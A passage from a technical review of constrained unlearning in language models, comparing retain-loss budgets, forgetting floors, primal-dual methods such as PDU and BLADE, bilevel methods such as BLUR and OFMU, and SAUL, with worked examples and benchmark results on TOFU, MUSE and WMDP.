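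A budget, such as a retain loss of at most 0.21, also lets anyone with the model and the retain set check whether the requirement is met. Ramirez and colleagues point out that relaxing a budget visibly changes the problem, whereas lowering the weight on the retain loss looks like routine tuning.

Someone still has to choose the percentage, and what it permits depends on the original retain loss. If that loss is 0.20, a 5% budget lets the typical probability of a correct token fall from 81.9% to 81.1%, which nobody would notice. If the retain set is ordinary prose with a loss of 2.0, the same budget lets the probability fall from 13.5% to 12.2%, a drop of about a tenth. If the model has memorised the retain set down to a loss of 0.01, the budget allows the loss to rise by only 0.0005, which leaves training almost no room to change the model.

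Some evidence suggests that 5% is far too high, at least for a developer who wants the forgetting to last. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, ran unlearning 50 times and then tried to restore the knowledge with further training. Forgetting that occurred before the retain loss rose by 0.1% survived, but most of the later forgetting was reversible. They found the 0.1% figure by trial and error, so it may not carry over to other models or methods. A budget lets a developer set the permitted damage in units they can interpret, but choosing the amount can take as much experimenting as choosing a weight.

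### Holding the loss at its starting value

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, allow no rise at all. They worked with image and text classifiers, and the first stage of their method solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{remote}}(\theta) = L_{\text{remote}}(\theta_0)$$

where θ₀ stands for the original model's parameters and the forget loss is the reversed cross-entropy of gradient ascent. L_remote is the average loss on only part of the retain set, the examples least related to the forget set. In one experiment the model had to forget aquarium fish. The 95 classes of images outside the fish family counted as remote, and the constraint left out the four other kinds of fish, because protecting them directly would have worked against the forgetting. A second stage of training tried to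 repair them afterwards.

With an equality constraint, the developer doesn't have to choose a tolerance, but does have to decide which examples are remote. Improvement on the remote examples also violates the constraint. This removes the incentive to overfit them, but would penalise a model that had really got better at them.

### A floor under forgetting

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, turn the problem round. They minimise the retain loss and require a set amount of forgetting:

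$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \ge \varphi$$

C_forget is a measure that rises as the model forgets, such as its cross-entropy on the forget set, and φ is the forgetting floor. Choi and colleagues object that the budget and the equality both keep the forget loss active until training ends, even after the model has forgotten the answers. With a floor, the forget loss can stop affecting training once the model has forgotten enough, and the rest of training is then spent on the retain set.

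A budget limits how much the retain loss can rise, and the developer accepts whatever forgetting that allows. If the developer sets a floor on forgetting instead, they know how much to expect but accept whatever damage it does to the model's other abilities. A company that answers a stream of deletion requests for a commercial chatbot would probably prefer the budget, while a developer who has to remove knowledge about pathogens before releasing a model has more reason to want the floor.

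The floor is harder to set than a budget, because the original model provides a reference point only for the budget. Choi and colleagues searched over a grid of values and settled on 10 for TOFU, 0.0015 for WMDP, 55 for the Harry Potter books and 40 for the BBC articles. The values differ so much because the measure of forgetting changes with the benchmark. A floor, like a weight, therefore depends on the units of the measure, and Choi and colleagues describe how to choose the threshold as an open problem.

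Their TOFU setting also goes further than their own principle of forgetting "no more than necessary" seems to require. They chose floors that reduced word overlap with the forgotten answers to around 0.03. In tests by Maini and colleagues, Llama-2 scored 0.36 before training on the invented authors. The models differ, but a score near zero is well below what a model that had never learned the answers would get.

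*Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the reverse form for image generators. It keeps the new model as close as possible to the original, subject to constraints that keep it away from the unwanted images. It also measures retention differently, since it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This comparison requires only the original model's output, not correct answers. A developer who used it on a language model would still have to choose the prompts on which to compare the two models.

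### Could a well-tuned weight do as well?

In theory, there are compromises that no weight can reach. Suppose training could produce any of three models:

| Model | Forget loss | Retain loss | Sum, w = 50 | Sum, w = 100 | Sum, w = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.00 | 60 | 110 | 160 |
| B | 6 | 1.05 | 58.5 | 111 | 163.5 |
| C | 0 | 1.10 | 55 | 110 | 165 |

Model C has the lowest sum when w is below 100, and model A has the lowest when w is above 100. No weight gives model B the lowest sum, even though B is the model that a developer who allows the retain loss to rise by 5% wants. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for a simple curve on which every weight leads to one of the two ends. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that, for linear models that learn several tasks at once, weighted sums cannot in general reach every best compromise and tend to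 miss the balanced ones.

Experimental results have been more favourable to the weighted sum. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that simply adding up the losses of several tasks, with standard techniques to stabilise training, matched or beat more complex algorithms. *AutoScale* (2025) cites many large experiments with similar results, and adds that finding good weights takes several training runs. But these experiments trained models to learn every task. In unlearning, one of the two tasks is to undo learning, so the tasks are likely to conflict more.

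The evidence from unlearning itself is thin. Entesari and colleagues ran every competing method at w = 1 without tuning w, and their own method used a different forget loss from the others. A better score for their method could therefore come from the constraint, the logit gap or a poor choice of w for the other methods. But on the BBC articles with a 13-billion-parameter Llama, gradient ascent plus a retain loss forgot about as much as their method and kept slightly more.

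Choi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding a forgetting floor to three existing methods on TOFU without changing the core of each. At similar levels of forgetting, the floor raised a combined score for kept knowledge by a modest two to five points out of 100. Cheng and colleagues concede that a carefully tuned fixed weight could in principle reach a similar compromise in the first stage of their method, but they argue that the constraint is more stable and less sensitive to settings.

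The case for a constraint is more that it avoids the search for a weight and states the requirement openly than that it produces a better final model. The case is weaker when retention is only a preference. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend a weight when no clear threshold exists, and many developers who say they want to keep "everything else" would struggle to name a threshold.

### Limiting the update itself

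A developer can also restrict how training may change the model, alone or together with a retain loss. The most familiar restriction is a low-rank adapter (LoRA). A layer's parameters form a large matrix W, and instead of changing all of it, training learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so training adjusts only 65,536. In the refusal experiments of Zeng and colleagues, adapters preserved almost all of the facts that the model was meant to keep but lost under full training. The developer chooses the rank, which limits the kinds of change training can make to a layer but not their size, so an adapter can still badly damage a model.

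Another restriction is to freeze most of the layers. Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe their entry in a competition to remove invented personal details and other documents from OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters. To find the layers that mattered, they scrambled the model's representation of a person's name, restored the original activity at one layer at a time, and watched for the right answer to return. The first six layers had the most influence, so they trained only those. They also let the weight on the retain loss grow with the damage:

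$$w = 0.3 \times 6^{\Delta} + 0.8$$

Here Δ is the rise in the retain loss since the first pass over the data. The weight is 1.1 when the loss has not risen, 2.6 after a rise of 1, and 11.6 after a rise of 2, up to a preset maximum. This is a compromise between a fixed weight and a constraint, because the weight increases as the retain loss rises but no limit is set on the loss itself.

Agrawal and Huang report that their one-billion-parameter model kept 88% of its score on the MMLU exam, which means very little because the model had almost no measurable ability to lose. Its score fell from 0.27 to 0.243, and guessing among four options gives 0.25. The seven-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.509 to 0.275, so it lost about nine tenths of its margin over guessing.

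Their smaller trials on the seven-billion-parameter model suggest that freezing the upper layers preserves the answers in the retain set but very little of the general ability that MMLU measures. The model answered 34% of the retain questions correctly when they trained every layer and 95% when they trained only the first six. Its MMLU score was 0.391 in the first case and 0.410 in the second, both far below the original 0.509.

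A third restriction is to stop training when the loss on a text the developer chooses passes a set limit, however much the model has forgotten by then. Sondej and Yang stopped as soon as the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, passed 100.1% of its starting value. Under that limit, the two older methods in their comparison each lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by at most one percentage point, so Sondej and Yang let those methods run to 103%.

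### Damage that the retain set misses

The stopping rule has an advantage over all the constraints above because it checks the model on text not used in training. A constraint on the retain loss covers only the retain examples, so a model required to keep its answers about invented authors can lose its ability to do arithmetic or use French without any change in the retain loss. Such abilities survive only to the extent that they depend on the same parameters as the retain examples.

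That dependence can be weak. One of the older methods that Sondej and Yang tested was a weighted sum of reversed cross-entropy and a retain loss. Training on the retain set protected the model's performance on WikiText poorly, and often failed to protect even retain examples held back from training. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their own position, that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. A weighted sum has the same problem, which is a reason to measure the retain loss on held-back examples whichever form the developer uses.

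Even within the retain set, a limit on average loss can allow severe damage to some answers. Suppose 1,000 retain questions have an average loss of 1.00, and the limit allows that average to rise by 5%. Unlearning raises the loss on 20 of the questions from 0.5 to 3.0 and leaves the other 980 unchanged. The total loss rises by 20 × 2.5 = 50, which brings the average to 1.05, so the model passes. But on those 20 questions, the typical probability of a correct token has fallen from 61% to 5%, so the model has effectively lost the answers.

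The same could happen to a whole author in the running example. If the 3,960 questions about the 198 kept authors have an average loss of 0.20, a 5% limit on the increase allows a total rise of 39.6. That entire rise could fall on one author's 20 questions, raising the loss on each by 1.98 and cutting the typical probability of a correct token from 82% to 11%. The author most likely to be affected is one who resembles the removed authors, perhaps another writer of historical fiction.

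A tighter budget on the average loss helps less than one would expect, because gains on some questions can offset damage to others. If training ruins the answers to the 20 questions but lowers the loss on each of the other 980 by 0.051, the average stays at 1.00, which satisfies even an equality constraint.

Cheng and colleagues observed this kind of offsetting on the forget set. In their second stage, they tried to restore the model's recognition of the other kinds of fish while holding the average loss on aquarium fish steady. The average stayed steady, but the model began to recognise aquarium fish again because its loss had dropped almost to zero on some of the pictures and risen on others. To prevent this, they sorted the losses on the forget set before and after, and penalised the squared differences between the two lists. The penalty reduced the share of forgotten training pictures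 that the model recognised from about 19% to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on new pictures of the other fish from 87% to 78%.

A developer could apply the same penalty to the retain set, and it would detect the 20 ruined questions in the example. But it would miss a swap in which 20 questions go from 0.5 to 3.0 and 20 others go from 3.0 to 0.5, because the sorted list would stay the same.

Another remedy is to give each group of retain examples its own budget:

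$$L_g(\theta) \le (1+\alpha)\,L_g(\theta_0) \quad \text{for every group } g$$

If the 20 questions form a group, their average may rise only from 0.5 to 0.525, so a rise to 3.0 breaks the constraint. It is practical to constrain a fairly large number of groups at once. Ramirez and colleagues cite work outside unlearning that imposed fairness constraints on 100 subgroups, though they also cite it as a case where the constraints did not carry over well enough to new data. The groups also have to match where the damage falls. If the 20 questions are spread evenly over ten groups of 100, each with an average of 1.00, every group rises to exactly 1.05 and passes.

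The strictest version limits the loss increase on each question, so the worst case counts instead of the average. The "worst-case" retain loss in *SAUL* guards against small changes to the model's parameters but still averages over the questions. A percentage would be a poor limit for single questions because, at 5%, a loss of 0.01 could rise only to 0.0105. A fixed allowance of, say, 0.1 per question avoids this problem and would catch all 20 ruined answers. But if even one kept answer depends on the same parameters as Carmen Montenegro's genre, its limit can block the forgetting altogether.

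## How does training satisfy both demands at once?

Gradient descent lowers a single number, so it cannot directly minimise the forget loss while keeping the retain loss under a limit. The standard remedy is to add the retain loss to the forget loss, multiplied by a weight that is adjusted during training. The weight rises when the retain loss is above the limit and falls when it is below.

### Turning a budget into a moving weight

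For the budget problem, the combined quantity is the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\left(L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \varepsilon\right)$$

The multiplier λ is zero or positive. Suppose that, for each model, we choose the λ that makes this quantity as large as possible. If the retain loss is above ε, raising λ makes the quantity grow without limit. If the retain loss is below ε, the bracket is negative, so the quantity is largest at λ = 0, where only the forget loss remains. A model that minimizes this largest value therefore has the lowest forget loss possible within the budget, so it solves the constrained problem.

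Nobody can train against an infinite penalty, so Entesari and colleagues reverse the order. They train the model at a given λ and then correct λ. The textbook version trains the model to completion for every value of λ, which is too expensive for a language model. Their method, primal-dual unlearning (PDU), begins with some passes over the data at a fixed λ and then alternates two small steps on each batch:

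1. Move the parameters one step against the gradient of L_forget + λ L_retain.
2. Change λ by a step size η times the violation, without letting it fall below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(L_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon)\right)$$

Suppose the budget is 2.10, λ starts at 1 and the step size is 5.

| Retain loss | Violation | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 0.20 | +1.00 | 2.00 |
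| 2.15 | 0.05 | +0.25 | 2.25 |
| 2.04 | −0.06 | −0.30 | 1.95 |

In the second row the retain loss has fallen, but λ still rises because the loss remains over budget. If the loss then stayed at 2.04, λ would reach zero after seven more steps, and the model would train on the forget loss alone until the retain loss exceeded the budget again.

The budget ε is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient in step 1. At any moment the model is training on an ordinary weighted sum, and the budget only changes the weight. This keeps training fast. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues timed PDU on a one-billion-parameter Llama with 400 TOFU questions to forget, it took 2.0 minutes, compared with 2.2 for gradient ascent with a fixed retain weight.

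The method enforces the budget only approximately. λ rises only after a violation, so the model spends part of its training over budget. The algorithm also measures the retain loss on one batch at a time, so with a step size of 5, a batch whose loss happens to be 0.1 higher raises λ by 0.5. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) used the same primal-dual algorithm to fine-tune a model under a limit on harm, and compared it with a method designed to respect the limit throughout training. Task performance differed by no more than 0.02 on three tasks, but the primal-dual algorithm led to more harm on two of them.

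A developer who wants to enforce a limit on every question, not just on the average, needs a multiplier for each question. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) tried this on the forget set, first with a separate multiplier for each example and then with a small network that predicts the multipliers. Both versions met the forgetting constraint on nearly all the examples, while standard unlearning methods often broke it. The network preserved the model's behaviour on the retain set at least as well as the separate multipliers did, with a divergence of 0.084 compared with 0.106.

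### Why BLADE keeps the multiplier high

PDU lowers λ as readily as it raises it. In the training curves that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues plot for the Harry Potter books, its retain loss swings up and down repeatedly. They blame the symmetric rule: λ falls while the model is within budget, forgetting takes over, the retain loss overshoots, and λ has to climb again. Their own method, BLADE, lowers λ more slowly than it raises it. With r for the violation, ρ for the step size and d for the decay, the rule is

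$$\lambda \leftarrow \begin{cases} \lambda + \rho\,|r| & \text{if } r > 0 \\ \lambda - d\,\rho\,|r| & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

On the same retain losses, with a step size of 5 and a decay of 0.1, λ goes to 2.00, then 2.25, then 2.22 instead of 1.95. If the loss stayed at 2.04, λ would take 74 more steps to reach zero instead of seven. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues describe the increase as permanent, but λ does fall, at a tenth of the speed. They want it to stay high because a violation means that, at the current weight, forgetting damages knowledge the model should keep. Lowering the weight quickly risks repeating the damage.

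BLADE also adds a quadratic penalty, which makes the combined quantity an augmented Lagrangian:

$$L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda r + \frac{\rho}{2}\max(0, r)^2$$

The penalty raises the effective weight on the retain gradient from λ to λ + ρr whenever the model is over budget. In the first row of the example, the weight becomes 1 + 5 × 0.20 = 2 immediately, whereas the plain rule applies a weight of 2 only from the next step. The penalty is zero when the model is within budget.

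It is unclear how much of BLADE's smoother training comes from the slow decay. BLADE used a step size of 0.1, while PDU used 5 on TOFU and 1 on the Harry Potter books, and a smaller step would reduce the swings by itself. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues varied the decay from 0.01 to 1, where the rule becomes symmetric, the combined score for forgetting and keeping changed by at most 0.07 on each of three benchmarks.

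On the Harry Potter books, they also removed both the multiplier and the penalty, and the score fell from 0.82 to 0.23. They conclude that adaptive enforcement is essential, but that run set λ to zero, which left the forgetting step with no retain term. A run with λ fixed at 1 would have shown whether adjusting the weight matters.

### Repairing before forgetting, or forgetting before repairing

In each round, BLADE first takes three steps of ordinary training on the retain set, which form the inner loop. It then measures the retain loss on a fresh batch and takes one step on the augmented Lagrangian. If that step pushes the retain loss above twice the budget, BLADE takes up to nine extra repair steps. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue for keeping forgetting out of the inner loop because forgetting is destructive and nothing restrains the inner loop while it runs. Otherwise, the model would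 take three destructive steps before any repair.

Reisizadeh and colleagues give the two levels the opposite roles in their method, BLUR. They argue that when a law or an ethical duty requires removal, a developer should not trade forgetting against anything. Their lower level finds all the models with the lowest possible forget loss, and the upper level picks the one among them with the lowest retain loss:

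$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} L_{\text{retain}}(\theta), \qquad \Theta = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

They illustrate this with a one-parameter model. The first loss, |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, is lowest everywhere from −1 to 1. The second, (θ − 2)², is lowest at 2. The first loss takes priority, so the solution to the two-level problem is θ = 1, the point closest to 2 that still minimizes the first loss.

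In practice BLUR has no loops. Each step combines the forget gradient with the part of the retain gradient that is at right angles to it:

$$u = \gamma\, g_f + g_r - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_f \rVert^2}\, g_f$$

Here g_f and g_r are the gradients of the forget and retain losses, γ sets the strength of forgetting, and each update moves the model's weights against u. Take g_f = (1, 0) and g_r = (−2, 1). An equally weighted sum gives u = (−1, 1), which raises the forget loss. BLUR with γ = 1 gives u = (1, 1), which lowers the forget loss but raises the retain loss. Such conflicts are common. When Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model with NPO on the BBC articles, the two gradients pointed in opposing directions most of the time.

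"Level" means different things in the two methods. BLUR's lower level has priority, while BLADE's inner loop runs earlier in each round and the budget protects retention. Each group nevertheless rejects the other's arrangement. Reisizadeh and colleagues say that reversing their order worked badly on their datasets, but they leave that case out of their paper. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested reversing their own order in a single run on the Harry Potter books, and the combined score fell from 0.82 to 0.51.

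The details of that run do not fit their argument well. With forgetting in the inner loop, the model kept almost exactly as much knowledge as before (0.651 against 0.658). It failed because λ kept growing and limited the forgetting, so the model still reproduced much of the books' text. Removing the repair loop entirely lowered the score on the same books only from 0.823 to 0.819. The repair steps may be small because they use plain gradient descent, while the forgetting step uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter and usually moves a model much further at a similar learning rate. On the BBC articles, though, three repair steps improved the results at all eight budgets the group tried.

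Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, also give forgetting priority, but with two real loops. The inner loop takes five or ten steps uphill on

$$\Phi(\theta) = C_{\text{forget}}(\theta) - \beta \cos\left(\nabla C_{\text{forget}},\, \nabla L_{\text{retain}}\right)$$

where C_forget is the cross-entropy on the forget set. If the two gradients point the same way, raising the loss on the forget set also raises it on the retain set. The cosine term penalises this and steers training towards changes that do less damage. The outer loop then takes one step downhill on

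$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert \nabla \Phi(\theta) \rVert^2$$

with a ρ that grows from round to round. The added term is meant to stop the repair from undoing the forgetting. At a peak of Φ the gradient is zero, and moving away from the peak makes it larger, which the term penalises. Solving the inner problem completely could take thousands of steps per round, so Asif and Amiri stop after a few and rely on the penalty for the rest.

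### Switching forgetting off

Choi and colleagues, who set a floor φ under forgetting, put the multiplier on the forget side:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \mu\,(\varphi - C_{\text{forget}})\right)$$

Each round of the SAUL method begins by updating λ. The model then takes a forgetting step only if λ is above zero. A retain step follows in either case.

Forgetting continues after the forget loss reaches the floor, until λ falls to zero. Choi and colleagues used a floor of 10 and a step size μ of 0.001 to remove 1% of the TOFU authors. With those settings, if λ is 0.10 and the forget loss is already 12, λ falls by 0.002 per step, so forgetting continues for another 50 steps. That equals ten passes over forty questions in batches of eight, so a short run could end before λ reaches zero.

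Forgetting in SAUL does not weaken much as λ shrinks. SAUL uses separate Adam optimisers for forgetting and retaining, and Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Multiplying the forget gradient by a slowly falling λ therefore hardly shortens the step. In SAUL, λ mainly turns forgetting on or off, whereas in PDU and BLADE it sets the balance between two losses within one gradient.

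SAUL also tests the floor under slightly worse conditions. It measures the forget loss after a tiny change to the parameters in the direction that would best restore the answers, so the floor has to hold there as well. Choi and colleagues say that this doesn't by itself protect against adversarial prompts or attempts to recover the knowledge. They tested each part of the method on TOFU with a score out of 100 for kept knowledge:

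| Version of SAUL | Kept knowledge |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.8 |
| Floor, with forgetting measured only at the current parameters | 66.0 |
| Neither the floor nor the shifted measurement | 61.2 |
| Shifted measurement without the floor | 57.3 |

Measuring forgetting at the shifted parameters helped only when there was a floor. Without one it made results worse, probably because it makes forgetting more aggressive, which does more damage if nothing switches it off. The full method took 267 seconds on a three-billion-parameter model, while a simpler version with only separate optimisers took 164 seconds.

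### What the theory guarantees

For any fixed λ, the lowest value of the Lagrangian is a lower bound on the best forget loss within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between that best forget loss and the highest of these lower bounds. If the gap is zero, some λ gives the right answer. Entesari and colleagues show that the gap is zero under two conditions from classical optimisation theory. Some model must be strictly within the budget, and both losses must be convex, meaning that the loss at the average of two points is never above the average of the losses at those points.

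The original model meets the budget set by Entesari and colleagues. On TOFU, BLADE sets its budget at 0.85 times the starting loss, so the original model exceeds it when training begins. BLADE's budget is much looser, at 3.2 times the starting loss, on MUSE and on KnowUndo, a benchmark of copyrighted and private material.

Convexity is the harder condition to meet. Cross-entropy and the logit gap that Entesari and colleagues use for forgetting are both convex in the logits, so the guarantee would hold if a developer could set every logit directly. But training sets the network's weights, which determine the logits through many nonlinear layers. Averaging the weights of two networks therefore doesn't average their logits, and the losses are not convex in the weights. Entesari and colleagues accept that a gap may remain, but argue that modern models are flexible enough to keep it small.

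The three models that showed the limits of a fixed weight also show what a gap does. The budget is again 1.05.

| Model | Forget loss | Retain loss | Lagrangian, λ = 100 | Augmented, λ = 70, ρ = 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.00 | 5 | 6.5 |
| B | 6 | 1.05 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 1.10 | 5 | 6.5 |

Model B is the right answer, with a forget loss of 6. The highest lower bound is 5, at λ = 100, so the gap is 1. An algorithm that trains fully at each λ never produces B. Below 100 it gets C, which is over budget, so λ rises, and above 100 it gets A, which is under budget, so λ falls. With the quadratic penalty, B has the lowest value in the last column, so an augmented Lagrangian can reach a compromise that no fixed weight would give, if the penalty is strong enough.

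*Unlearning in Diffusion Models* lists signs of a large gap in practice, including a constraint that stays broken, a multiplier that oscillates, and forgetting that stops improving as the thresholds tighten. PDU's swings on the Harry Potter books fit that description, although too large a step size would also cause them.

BLUR and OFMU have proofs that cover non-convex losses, but their guarantees are weaker. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared gradient of BLUR's forget loss. The bound shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Their proof assumes that both losses are bounded, which cross-entropy is not. Asif and Amiri prove that OFMU converges to a stationary point of its outer objective, which they note may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point.

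The gradient of the forget loss can vanish even when a model has forgotten nothing. The gradient is small when the model is almost certain of an answer, so a model that has memorised the forget set perfectly is also close to a stationary point. OFMU's penalty is small for such a model, and only the gradient ascent steps in the inner loop move training away from it. If the forget loss is cross-entropy, those steps have no maximum to reach, because the loss has no upper limit.

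BLADE clamps the entropy in its forget loss, which keeps the loss and its gradient bounded. Its proofs cover only this loss and don't show that training ends within the budget. So for all these methods, a developer has to measure the retain loss and the forgetting after training instead of relying on the algorithm.

### How the methods compare

Entesari and colleagues tested PDU on TOFU, where the model had to forget 10% of the authors. They compared it with DPO, NPO, SimNPO, RMU, and gradient ascent plus a retain loss, scoring each method from 0 to 1 on utility and forget success. Utility measures how much other knowledge the model keeps. Forget success combines how unlikely the right answers have become, how little the replies overlap with them, and how the model ranks right answers against wrong ones.

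| Model | Original utility | PDU utility | PDU forget success | Best forget success among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 (RMU) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.68 (NPO) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.90 (RMU) |
| Gemma 7B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.74 (NPO) |

PDU produced the most forgetting on every model by this measure and noticeably reduced utility only on Gemma. But none of these figures has error bars or a stated number of seeds, the random starting settings that researchers vary between runs. PDU did less well on the BBC articles. With the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, its overlap with the forgotten material was 0.29, the lowest of any unlearning method, but its score for kept knowledge was also the lowest, at 0.40. Gradient ascent plus a retain loss scored 0.33 for overlap and 0.48 for kept knowledge.

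Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran BLADE and PDU with five seeds each. The table gives their combined scores, next to the best of six other methods.

| Benchmark and model | BLADE | PDU | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 1%, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| TOFU 5%, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| TOFU 10%, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| TOFU 1%, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
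| TOFU 5%, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| TOFU 10%, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| MUSE books, Llama 2 7B | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| MUSE news, Llama 2 7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| KnowUndo copyright, Llama 2 7B | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| KnowUndo privacy, Llama 2 7B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

PDU outperforms BLADE on the news articles and, with the three-billion-parameter model, when 10% of the authors are to be forgotten. At 5%, PDU leads by only 0.001, which is a tie. BLADE's advantage on TOFU shrinks as the forget set grows. BLADE took 12.8 minutes for the 10% task on the smaller model, six times as long as PDU, though it used less memory. It also kept working on the news articles when the requests became larger or came one after another, while PDU failed.

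The main table in Choi and colleagues' paper gives results, averaged over five runs, for making the one-billion-parameter Llama forget 1% of the authors in TOFU. They tuned most of the methods to reach a word overlap of about 0.03 with the forgotten answers, so the comparison is mainly of what each model keeps. Kept knowledge is GPT-5.1's score, out of 100, for answers about the retained authors, real authors and the world. The table below adds their results for forgetting 10% of the authors. Sharp Min–Max is an earlier method that also takes small parameter changes into account, shown here with SAUL's floor added.

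| Method | Kept, 1% | Overlap, 1% | Kept, 10% | Overlap, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.9 | 0.87 | 80.9 | 0.82 |
| SAUL | 72.8 | 0.02 | 76.9 | 0.01 |
| Sharp Min–Max with a floor | 67.1 | 0.01 | 82.0 | 0.01 |
| PDU | 66.2 | 0.17 | 77.1 | 0.03 |
| BLUR | 71.4 | 0.28 | 79.5 | 0.33 |

SAUL is clearly ahead on the 1% forget set, since BLUR's similar score comes with far more leakage. On the 10% set, SAUL falls behind Sharp Min–Max and is level with PDU. On the three-billion-parameter model, SAUL scored highest for retained knowledge at every forget-set size, but those tables leave out PDU and BLUR. On WMDP, where all the methods had reduced hazardous knowledge to near chance level, SAUL and BLUR scored almost the same on the MMLU exam (54.2% and 54.0%).

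In each of these comparisons, the group that proposed the winning method also ran the tests, and BLUR's results show how much that can matter. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that BLUR scored 0.55 for utility on the 10% TOFU task with the one-billion-parameter model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues got 0.09 on the same task, with large differences between seeds. Choi and colleagues got 0.58. They also reproduced BLUR's published score for forgetting, but the model's replies still revealed many of the answers.

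Other groups have reproduced PDU's results more closely. On that task, Entesari and colleagues report a utility of 0.60, and the two rival groups found 0.59 and 0.60, with little overlap left between the replies and the forgotten answers. Neither rival group had a reason to favor PDU, so the evidence that it keeps TOFU utility near the original level is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the newer methods.

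## What else does the model lose when the answers go?

Making a model forget some answers usually damages others, and the damage tends to be worst in closely related knowledge. A test of general ability may miss this damage entirely.

### Why forgetting spreads

A language model uses the same internal features to answer different questions. The features it relies on to answer a question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, for example, also help it answer questions about novelists or historical fiction. *Entanglement* is the sharing of features between facts the model should forget and facts it should keep.

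A toy model with two parameters scores the right answer to a question by multiplying each parameter by the strength of one feature in the question and adding the results. The question about Montenegro has feature strengths (0.8, 0.6), and a question about a similar author has (1, 0). To lower Montenegro's score as fast as possible, training changes the parameters by (−0.8, −0.6). This lowers her score by 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, but it also lowers the similar author's score by 0.8. A question with feature strengths (0.6, −0.8) keeps its score because the effects of the two changes cancel out.

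The same calculation works approximately for a real model if the steps are small. If g_f and g_r are the gradients of the forget and retain losses, a forgetting step of size η changes the retain loss as follows:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta - \eta\, g_f) \approx L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_f \cdot g_r$$

When g_f · g_r is negative, the step raises the retain loss, and the gradients conflict. The cosine of the angle between them measures how strongly they conflict, from 0 when they are at right angles to −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the toy model, where the retain loss is the similar author's score with its sign reversed, the cosine is −0.8.

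*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the loss of general ability to penalising every token in the text to be forgotten, including common words. Training that makes "writes" and "in" less likely in a sentence about Montenegro may make them less likely in other sentences too.

### What projection keeps and gives up

One remedy is to remove the conflicting part of the forget gradient before each step:

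$$g_f' = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

In the toy model, g_f = (0.8, 0.6) and g_r = (−1, 0), so the projected gradient is (0, 0.6). A step against it doesn't change the similar author's score, but it lowers Montenegro's by 0.36 instead of 1. In general, projection keeps a fraction 1 − c² of the forgetting, where c is the cosine between the two gradients. At a cosine of −0.99, about 2% of the forgetting remains.

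Training can make up for this with more or longer steps, but they may cause damage elsewhere. To lower Montenegro's score by 1 without changing the first parameter, training has to lower the second by 1.67. The score of a third question that depends only on the second feature then falls by 1.67, rather than the 0.6 it would have fallen without projection. Projection protects the examples in the retain set, but may do more damage to those left out.

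BLUR, the two-level method described earlier, projects the retain gradient instead, so that repairs don't undo the forgetting. In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) avoid the conflict by comparing the two gradients in each part of the model and training only the parts where the directions differ enough and the forget gradient is large. On two seven-billion-parameter models, this raised their success measure by an average of 8% over existing methods, though they describe the forgetting on private facts as modest.

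### Close relatives and distant ones

Cheng and colleagues measured the difference in damage between remote examples and *adjacent* ones, the retain examples closest to the forget set. Most of their results come from image classifiers. In the aquarium fish experiment, the classifier sorted pictures into 20 broad groups, and all five kinds of fish belonged to the group "fish". It had to stop answering "fish" for aquarium fish but keep answering it for the other four kinds, so the entanglement was about as strong as it could be.

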